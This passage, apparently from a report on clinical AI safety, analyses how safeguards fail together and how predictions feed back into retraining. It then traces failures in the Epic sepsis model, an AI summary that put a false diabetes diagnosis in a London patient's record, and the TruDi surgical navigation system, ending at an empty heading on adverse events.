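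A common cause is one condition that weakens several safeguards at once. Suppose an AI image reader misses a small tumour on a woman's chest X-ray during a flu outbreak, when staff are short. The shortage weakens three safeguards that could have caught the error. The radiologist has twice the usual number of scans and only glances at hers, the hospital has suspended the weekly session in which a colleague rereads a sample of scans, and her clinic has cancelled the appointment at which a doctor would have asked about her cough.

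Failures can combine through feedback, in which the AI's output changes care and therefore the data that people use to judge or retrain the model. Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will be readmitted, and a nurse phones those at high risk. The calls help many of these patients stay well at home. An analyst then concludes that the model overestimates risk and retrains it. The new scores are lower, so the nurse makes fewer calls and more patients return to hospital.

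Only some of these combinations are compound failures. In the surgical example, the scribe and the doctor who signed its note both failed to do what the design relied on them to do. On the children's ward, the pharmacist who corrected the doses did her job well, but the hospital fell short if its design relied on staff to report faulty recommendations and gave them no way to do so.

### Layers that fail together

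The psychologist James Reason proposed the best-known model of how safeguards work together. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, explains that each barrier between a hazard and a patient is like a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses that open and close at random, and harm occurs when holes in all the slices line up.

Reason also distinguished between active and latent failures, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (2023) describes. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line workers, such as a doctor signing a note without reading it. Latent failures arise from management decisions or flawed design, such as a purchasing process that gives accuracy little weight. This distinction improved on blaming whoever made the last mistake, because it directs investigators to decisions made long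 before the accident.

The weak point of the Swiss cheese model is the idea that the holes in the safeguards line up by chance. If safeguards fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their separate probabilities. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 error in 1,000.

But safeguards may all be weaker at the same time. In the next example, each of the three safeguards misses half of the errors on the busiest 10% of shifts and about 5.6% on the rest, so each still misses 10% on average.

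| | Share of shifts | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest shifts | 10% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Other shifts | 90% | 5.6% | 0.017% |
| All shifts | 100% | 10% | 1.3% |

The overall figure is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.00017, or about 13 errors in 1,000. That is 13 times as many as the independent calculation predicts, and almost all of them get through on busy shifts. The true number would probably be higher, because the example assumes that errors are spread evenly across shifts, but busy shifts have more patients and so more chances for error.

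A hospital that audits each safeguard separately would measure a 10% miss rate in both situations. To tell them apart, it has to follow the same errors through all three safeguards and count how often the safeguards fail together. Which situation the hospital is in affects what it should improve.

| Change | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that is also weaker on busy shifts | 6.3 |
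| Add a fourth safeguard that always misses 10% | 1.3 |
| Cut each safeguard's miss rate on busy shifts from 50% to 20% | 1.0 |

A fourth safeguard would stop nine-tenths of the remaining errors if the safeguards were independent, but only half if the same overload weakens it. Extra staff on busy shifts could prevent more errors than another check by the same tired people. So could an automatic dose limit, which works as well on a busy shift as on a quiet one.

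Besides workload, another possible common cause is a difficult case, which can lead both the AI and its reviewer to make mistakes. Models can also share weaknesses. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave a misleading estimate of how often they would all fail. A hospital that uses the same language model to draft notes and to check them may therefore be adding much less protection than its staff believe.

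Failures at different hospitals can also share a cause. According to *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, hospitals that buy a model from one vendor may also copy its threshold, documentation and working practices, so the same failure can occur at all of them. A patient who seeks a second opinion elsewhere could get the same wrong answer from the same software. One correction can also repair a shared product everywhere, but somebody has to notice the pattern across sites.

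Reason's model can fairly be read as allowing for common causes, since one latent failure, such as a decision to cut staff, could open holes in several slices. This makes the model a useful prompt for investigators. But the usual drawing shows separate slices with unrelated holes, and a manager who estimates risk from it is likely to multiply the slices' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

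### Predictions that change what happens

Feedback is harder to detect than a common cause because it alters the evidence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that influences the outcome it predicts through the decisions it prompts. A forecast that a patient will be readmitted can turn out wrong because it prompts care that keeps the patient at home. If doctors respond to a forecast of death by withdrawing life-saving treatment, their response can make the forecast come true.

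When a prediction is self-fulfilling, the model can appear to perform better as patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

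Some invented figures show what happens to the AUROC. The centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Deaths within six months | 400 | 500 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A hundred more people die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. An administrator who monitored only this measure would conclude that the model was working better. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment helped patients on average. A model that is accurate on past records can still cause harm in this way, because the conditions they identified for harm do not depend on that accuracy.

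Doctors do use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that would probably be futile. Withholding a burdensome treatment is right if it would not have worked, so this use doesn't mean the score harms anyone. The danger arises when the treatment would have helped and nobody checks.

A rising AUROC is not always a bad sign either. Its meaning depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now, as van Amsterdam and colleagues set out:

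| Patients treated under the new policy | Patients treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

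The top row shows the cancer centre, and the bottom row shows the more familiar case of a new preventive treatment for high-risk patients. If the treatment works, these patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, which makes the groups harder to tell apart and lowers the model's AUROC. A hospital might then withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

These rules hold only if the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real treatment decisions are rarely so uniform. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model introduced without proper evaluation may have caused harm.

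Checking calibration would reveal a change at the cancer centre, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of these patients now survive. But a mismatch can also occur because the model has helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on the change. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, and a hospital that treats every such loss as drift will sometimes try to correct a change that has helped patients.

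### Retraining on altered data

Recalibrating or retraining the model because of this misreading can change patients' care. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of septic shock, on a ward where the software raises an alert at 30%. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half the cases, so 20 patients develop shock instead of 40. An analyst sees that the model predicted twice as many cases as occurred and recalibrates it, so similar patients now get a score of 20%. These patients no longer trigger an alert, so 40 in every 100 develop shock. The next recalibration would raise the scores again, and the cycle could repeat. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

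When a mistaken prediction is self-fulfilling, retraining makes it look more certain. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO might have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't learn this because it hasn't used ECMO on these transplant patients.

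Simulations suggest how quickly such loops could develop. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records from 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. The researchers trained models to predict death and updated them repeatedly on later patients. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death, as if the doctor had switched to palliative care.

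When doctors always trusted the model, its false-positive rate kept rising with successive updates. In one test that began with a rate of 20%, the AUROC stayed stable throughout. A regularly updated model did much better than one left unchanged since 1997 when there was no feedback, but did worse when there was. Earlier research had favoured retraining only on the past year's patients for adapting to new record systems, but this was among the worst methods. Hospitals therefore face a conflict, because retraining on recent data is also a standard remedy for drift.

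The rise was slower when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time, so users' behaviour affected how fast the model deteriorated. Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as its false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not another. As the researchers say, this is a worst-case analysis. They assumed that whenever doctors trusted a wrong prediction of death, the patient died. In reality, some of these patients would survive without treatment, and many doctors would continue treating them.

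A later simulation, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems and allowed for different levels of trust and treatment success. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if developers trained it after the hospital had begun using a different model, for kidney injury. When the two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that checks its models one at a time could miss this interaction.

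Both studies are simulations, so they show a hazard, not actual injuries to patients. They still support recording when staff use a model, a simple precaution that Vaid and colleagues suggest. If the record also includes whether staff followed the model's advice, an analyst can separate patients whose care the model may have changed from the rest. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a fall in apparent accuracy may be a good sign if clinicians were following the recommendations closely.

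Better evidence comes from patients whose care the model did not influence. According to *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025), a hospital can pause the programme that responds to the scores, or test the model on the control group of a randomised trial. A pause is hard to justify once a treatment is known to work. A control group is easier to arrange at launch, when the hospital can randomly choose which teams get the model first. Comparing patients' outcomes between the teams also shows whether the model helps, which measures of predictive accuracy cannot show.

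Developers can instead build a model that predicts what would happen to each patient with and without treatment. At the cancer centre, such a model could have shown that people with fast-growing tumours would benefit most from treatment. Building one requires data from large trials, or observational records that show why doctors treated some patients and not others, and these are often unavailable.

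### The argument that failures span levels

One reason to expect failures to span levels is that people design each part assuming that someone else has prevented errors or will correct them. A company that sells AI scribes expects doctors to correct the notes. Doctors expect their hospital to have bought a scribe that rarely names the wrong drug. The hospital expects a regulator or purchasing agency to have checked the scribe, but the regulator or agency may rely on what the company tells it. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes followed much the same pattern.

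Relying on others is reasonable, since nobody could use a product if every doctor had to validate it alone, but people often don't check whether that reliance is justified. *Validation is not enough* (2026) argues that developers, buyers and regulators treat a model's results on past data as evidence that it will remain reliable, even though test conditions rarely last in everyday care. As a result, each part of the system gets less support from the others than its designers assumed.

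Shortages of time and money add to the problem because they affect every level. A health service short of money may buy a cheaper product, give doctors less time to check it and leave the monitoring job vacant. If one part fails, the parts that should compensate are likely to be weak for the same reason. If so, harm should usually involve weaknesses at more than one level, and fixing only the model would leave patients exposed to the next error.

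One objection is that investigators mainly see harm that got past every check. If a model produces 1,000 wrong outputs and clinicians stop 900, the other 100 reach patients. Those 100 all involve both a model failure and an interaction failure, but they are only 10% of the wrong outputs. An investigator who studied only those 100 cases would conclude that failures always occur at more than one level.

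The objection is correct about failures in general. If the claim is only about harm, the 100 cases are the right ones to study, but the share of compound failures among them depends heavily on how many checks the hospital has. Without clinician review, all 1,000 errors would have reached patients and none would have involved an interaction failure. A high share can therefore be a sign of strong defences, and it could fall as hospitals let AI act without review, even if more patients were injured.

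Investigators can also nearly always find another contributing cause. If a service has ten parts and each has a lapse on 20% of ordinary days, at least one part will have a lapse on 89% of days. Finding a lapse on the day of an accident therefore proves little unless lapses are less common on days without accidents. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) explains that the assumptions behind an accident model also shape the analysis and its results. The domino model of the 1930s led investigators mostly to faults in people. Investigators who start from Reason's model will look for faults in management and will probably find some.

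The fault and prevention tests answer part of this objection by excluding lapses that made no difference. But if nobody wrote the design down, the investigator has to reconstruct it after the accident, and may be tempted to decide that somebody should have been checking. Hospitals could reduce this problem by recording before launch what each part is supposed to do.

Some failures have one sufficient cause. The committee that lowered a threshold until its team could not keep up caused harm even though neither the model nor the staff had failed. The Thai rule on unreadable photographs was enough by itself to send patients on unnecessary journeys. Harm therefore does not always come from a combination of failures, though it may often do so.

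### Evidence that could support "often"

A collection of cases can show that failures combine and how, but not how often. Measuring how often requires a count of all the relevant events, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no estimate of AI-related harm based on such a count. When the number of uses is unknown, Pan and colleagues use incident stories only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

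The Kenyan review comes closer because doctors examined consultations whether or not anything had gone wrong. More than half of the harmful recommendations entered the record, and in those cases both the model and the clinical officer may have failed. But the review covered only one tool, and the reviewers did not judge whether staffing or purchasing had contributed.

A stronger study would randomly sample cases of AI-assisted care at many hospitals and follow each one to the patient's outcome. It would include errors that somebody caught and similar cases in which nothing went wrong. Reviewers would judge each part against duties written down in advance, without knowing whether the patient was injured. Two reviewers would classify each case separately, to show how much the classification depends on the reviewer.

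Even a large study might find few injuries. If 30 of 50 harmful events were compound, the estimate would be 60%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. This result would show that compound failures are common among harmful events, though not necessarily that they are the majority.

A health service could test the claim about shared pressures more directly by randomly giving some clinics extra time to review AI output and report faults, then planting the same harmless test errors in every clinic. If lack of time weakens several safeguards together, fewer errors should get past all the safeguards in the clinics with more time, and the reduction should be larger than the safeguards' separate miss rates would predict if they were independent.

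## Three cases traced through the levels

Until researchers run trials of that kind, individual cases offer the closest view of how failures combine. Three well-known cases involve a score that warns of sepsis, a program that summarises letters for a family doctor's practice, and a system that guides surgeons' instruments inside the head. The evidence for them differs. Researchers have tested the sepsis score repeatedly, a journalist checked a false summary from the letter program against the patient's other records, and most claims about the surgical system come from unconfirmed reports and two lawsuits.

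### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a sepsis score that runs inside those records. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores for 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine with their outcomes over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic, its developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

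The gap between the two sets of results comes largely from how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed out that clinicians miss some cases. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Singh considered Epic's definition too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though he did not call the company's analysis wrong.

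*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes antibiotics, so the score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion and then appear to predict the diagnosis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients had received any relevant tests or treatment.

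The same problem may appear in the 2021 figures. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients it missed received antibiotics in time. The model therefore flagged about 39% of the patients doctors treated promptly but only about 21% of those they treated late, who most needed an alert.

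Wong and colleagues worked from past records and did not measure how staff responded to alerts. They inferred that alert fatigue was likely because seven out of eight alerts were false. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that in April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses there complained of too many sepsis alerts and the university paused them.

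Records from 24 hospitals in four health systems supported what the nurses had noticed. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not check how many of the extra alerts were correct. Still, monitoring worked as it should, because the nurses noticed a problem and the university acted on it within weeks.

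Monitoring before the launch was much weaker. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, but Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* says the researchers described theirs as the first independent validation. A hospital with Epic's records could add the score easily, and the researchers also blamed loose federal regulation. Epic says its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, but a hospital can know how a score works without knowing how accurate it will be for its own patients. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* uses the score as one of its two main cases, an example of one vendor's product exposing many hospitals to the same failure.

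Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before launch. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

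A higher threshold could have reduced the number of false alerts, but it could not have caught more of the missed cases. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Michigan Medicine had adopted the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The 183 patients might have benefited from the alerts, but the model produced about 38 alerts for each of them.

A better argument for Epic is that hospitals may otherwise use something worse. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says the model caught more sepsis than SIRS, an older set of criteria based on signs such as temperature and pulse, and flagged 27% fewer patients. This is Epic's own analysis, but SIRS is the right comparison for a hospital that would otherwise rely on it.

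None of these studies shows that the model injured a patient. About 680 patients with sepsis at Michigan received neither an alert nor timely antibiotics, but doctors would probably have treated them late without the model too, unless a low score had reassured a clinician. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in one emergency department that randomly assigned 598 patients to have their alerts shown to clinicians or silenced. Patients whose clinicians saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner. Epic cites a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with 4% lower mortality among patients with sepsis, though an association does not establish that the alerts saved lives.

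Running the model silently on local patients before launch is the change most likely to have stopped the failure. Michigan's researchers used the kind of records any Epic customer would have, so an early adopter could have made the same comparison and warned the others. A better training target would have repaired the model itself, but only after someone had discovered the fault.

### Later tests of the sepsis model

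*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs for the original model at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

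Epic released version 2 in 2022. It trained the model on Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ damage, and let hospitals adjust it to their own records. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, done before deciding whether to use it. Tuttle and colleagues did a silent test at Tufts Medicine. The table gives results per hospital visit.

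| Hospitals | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| The same four | 2, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts, 2024 | 2, not adjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

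Version 2 ranked patients better than version 1 in all four systems that ran both, but most of its alerts were still false. At Michigan, for example, version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for version 1 in the earlier study at the same specificity of 83%. However, only 4.1% of the newer visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% of the earlier stays, so the positive predictive value rose by just one percentage point. The comparison is approximate because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

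The new version seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. In the four health systems, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers used just the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they used scores up to the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used scores up to the first lactate order. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' suspicions.

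Evaluating alerts once per visit can also make them seem more reliable than a nurse would find them. For a patient who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues' per-visit analysis took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it ignored any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it took the highest score from the whole stay. They then checked each hour's score against what happened in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

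Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce alert fatigue, and Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study. At Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts caused later correct ones to be muted. If so, muting caused some of the model's false alarms to lead to missed cases. But their study is a preprint from a single health system, and it used the unadjusted model. The other two studies found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis in the next four to twelve hours.

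Hospitals still need to test version 2 locally. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Michigan would catch fewer cases if it copied Emory's setting. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in live care, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether version 2 improved patients' survival.

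### The false diabetes record in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties who didn't have diabetes received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. Nolan (2025) reviewed the man's medical records and reported the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, published by Fortune on 20 July. The records contained a summary "generated by Annie AI", a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes for a patient's record.

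The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention. It described chest pain and breathlessness, probably from heart disease, as well as type 2 diabetes. It also listed medicines and doses. The document it summarised was supposedly from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

The output was plainly wrong for this patient, but the cause is less clear, and Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions. The tool may have invented the details when it could not read the hospital's letter. However, the address looks like placeholder text, so the tool may also have correctly summarised a sample document that had got into the practice's files. In that case the original fault would be in the data feed, and a more accurate language model would not have prevented the error.

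Matthew Noble, a doctor who represented the NHS, told Fortune that a medical summariser at the practice spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". Only Noble's statement supports this account. If it is right, the correction never reached the record because the summariser saved the wrong version, not because they trusted the AI too much.

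The practice's main safeguard was that a person reviewed every document before anyone filed it or acted on it. Fortune reports that Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, and that tools in this class need a clinician's review before their output enters the record. Noble spoke of "a human reviewer", so it is unclear whether the summariser was a clinician or whether a clinician also checked the entry. Either way, the draft entered the record uncorrected.

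Brendan Delaney, a family doctor and professor at Imperial College London, told Fortune that many such products should be in Class 2a, which has stricter controls. Anima was seeking that classification. According to the blog rationals, however, the UK medicines regulator published guidance in July 2026 that exempts voice software from device regulation if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. If the regulator treated document tools the same way, patients would depend even more on the reviewer.

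The man worried briefly about the letter, then assumed it was an administrative mistake. He had already booked a blood test for the next day, and the nurse there questioned the diagnosis. Fortune presumes that the false summary led to the invitation, which is likely but not confirmed. He suffered no injury, delay or denial of care, so the event was a near miss. An emergency doctor, however, might have acted on the false heart condition or the list of medicines.

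Noble called the event "a one-off case of human error". "Human error" is a fair description of the last step, since the practice relied on the summariser to save the right version. People also make such slips with documents written without AI. But this slip was dangerous only because the draft contained a false diagnosis, so the AI's output also contributed. Another NHS worker similarly told Fortune that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

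The way the work was organised probably fell short too. Interruptions are normal in a busy practice, so a process that lets one interruption put a rejected draft into the record requires more concentration than people can sustain. By the fault and prevention tests, this was probably a compound failure with contributions at all three levels. The system-level contribution is the least certain, because neither Anima nor the NHS has described how the software handles saved drafts.

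The label also affects who pays when such an error injures someone. According to the rationals blog, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against legal claims, warned in a June 2026 report that UK law could make clinicians and the NHS a "liability sink" for faults in AI, because the law doesn't clearly define AI systems as products. The society has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but an official finding of human error would also direct a claim towards clinicians or the NHS.

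The description "one-off" has less support. Noble gave no evidence that anyone had searched for similar entries, and this one was discovered because the man had a blood test the next day. The Healthwatch cases, though mostly from AI scribes, show that it was not the only false AI-written entry in NHS records, and the watchdog warned in Stanciuc's report that such errors may persist if the patient doesn't catch them. The practice could have tested the claim by searching its records for "Health Hospital" and checking a sample of Annie's other summaries.

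An automatic check of the sender's name against a list of real hospitals would have stopped this entry, however busy the summariser was, but it would miss a false diagnosis attributed to a real hospital. Software that discards the original draft once a reviewer starts editing would protect against more kinds of error, provided the reviewer notices them.

If the summariser had saved the right version, the patient would have had an accurate record, but the correction would probably have hidden the model's failure from everyone outside the practice.

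### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi helps ear, nose and throat surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device, which had been on sale for about three years. According to Acclarent, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

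A Reuters investigation of the device in February 2026 found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

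Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. Reuters does not give the number of operations that used TruDi, so the increase does not show whether the device became more dangerous. The number of reports per operation would be unchanged if surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, and would have tripled if they used it three times as often. The reports are also unconfirmed and not designed to establish causes.

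It is also unclear whether the alleged errors came from the machine-learning part of the system. Acclarent describes that part as dealing with anatomy and routes, whereas most of the alleged errors concern the position of instruments. A faulty tracking sensor or poor alignment between the scan and the patient's head could produce a wrong position. Machine learning could still be responsible if, for example, it mislabelled the anatomy, so that a correctly tracked instrument appeared to be in a safe place.

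Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas. Each had an operation to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon, Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Both allege damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, followed by a stroke. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records show he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not verify either patient's allegations or review those records, which are under a protective order.

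If the lawyer's account is correct, the surgeon may have accepted a wrong display, which would be an interaction failure even if he had no reason to doubt it. But the two operations shared a surgeon as well as a device, and surgeons can also damage this artery without a navigation system. The surgeon's lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the continuing litigation.

Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent's president at the time wanted to add AI "as a marketing tool", and that the company knew or should have known that the AI made the system less reliable. A federal database shows that Acclarent paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The payments do not show that he did anything wrong or that the device was faulty, but a hospital would need to know about them before taking his advice on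 which system to buy.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the device, its AI and any alleged injury. It says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. That is a reasonable objection to using the reports as proof, but it does not show that the device is safe. Both lawsuits were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation.

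Regulators may not have been well placed to settle the question. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing important staff. Reuters also cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. This was about twice the recall rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The study gives reason for concern about how thoroughly companies test AI devices before selling them, but it provides no specific evidence about TruDi.

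The possible causes of the injuries would require different fixes, so nobody can identify the single change that would have prevented them until the cause is known.

| Possible cause | Level | Change that might have prevented the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Software labelled the anatomy wrongly | Model | Correcting or withdrawing the machine-learning function |
| Faulty tracking or a poorly aligned scan | System | A check of the displayed position against a known landmark before the operation |
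| Surgeon relied on a display that conflicted with other signs | Interaction | Stopping to confirm the position by another method |
| Surgical complication unrelated to navigation | None | No change to TruDi |

The causes could also occur together. The software version, the raw tracking data and a recording of the surgeon's screen would help investigators distinguish them.

### How the combinations and the evidence compare

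The table compares how failures may have combined in each case and how strong the evidence is at each level.

| | Epic sepsis model, version 1 | London diabetes record | TruDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of combination | Common cause across hospitals; probable amplification through false alerts | Propagation from the draft to the record and probably to the invitation | Propagation from the display to the operation, if the lawsuits are right |
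| Model failure | Measured | Wrong output confirmed, cause unknown | Alleged |
| Interaction failure | Likely but not measured | Stated by the NHS | Possible |
| System failure | Well supported | Probable | Alleged |
| Effect on patients | No injury shown | Near miss | Serious injuries reported, cause disputed |

Among the three cases, the most serious injuries have the weakest evidence about their cause, partly because of differences in what was recorded and who can see it. Michigan had stored the sepsis scores alongside patients' outcomes, so researchers could test the model without waiting for anyone to be injured. In London, the entry included the AI's name, and the patient could request his own records. In the TruDi cases, the most useful records are under a court order, and the public has only brief reports that were never meant to determine causes.

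The Epic studies can estimate how often the model errs but cannot show that it changed the outcome for any particular patient. In the London case, one error can be traced from the draft almost to the eye clinic, but there is no error rate. The TruDi reports provide neither a rate nor a confirmed sequence of events, so an increase from 8 reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate the device but not enough to conclude that AI caused the injuries.

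## What incident reports show, and how a single failure is investigated

The TruDi reports are a small part of MAUDE, a public database of medical device reports run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA when a moderate- or high-risk device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Several groups of researchers have searched MAUDE for reports about devices that use AI.

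### Adverse events

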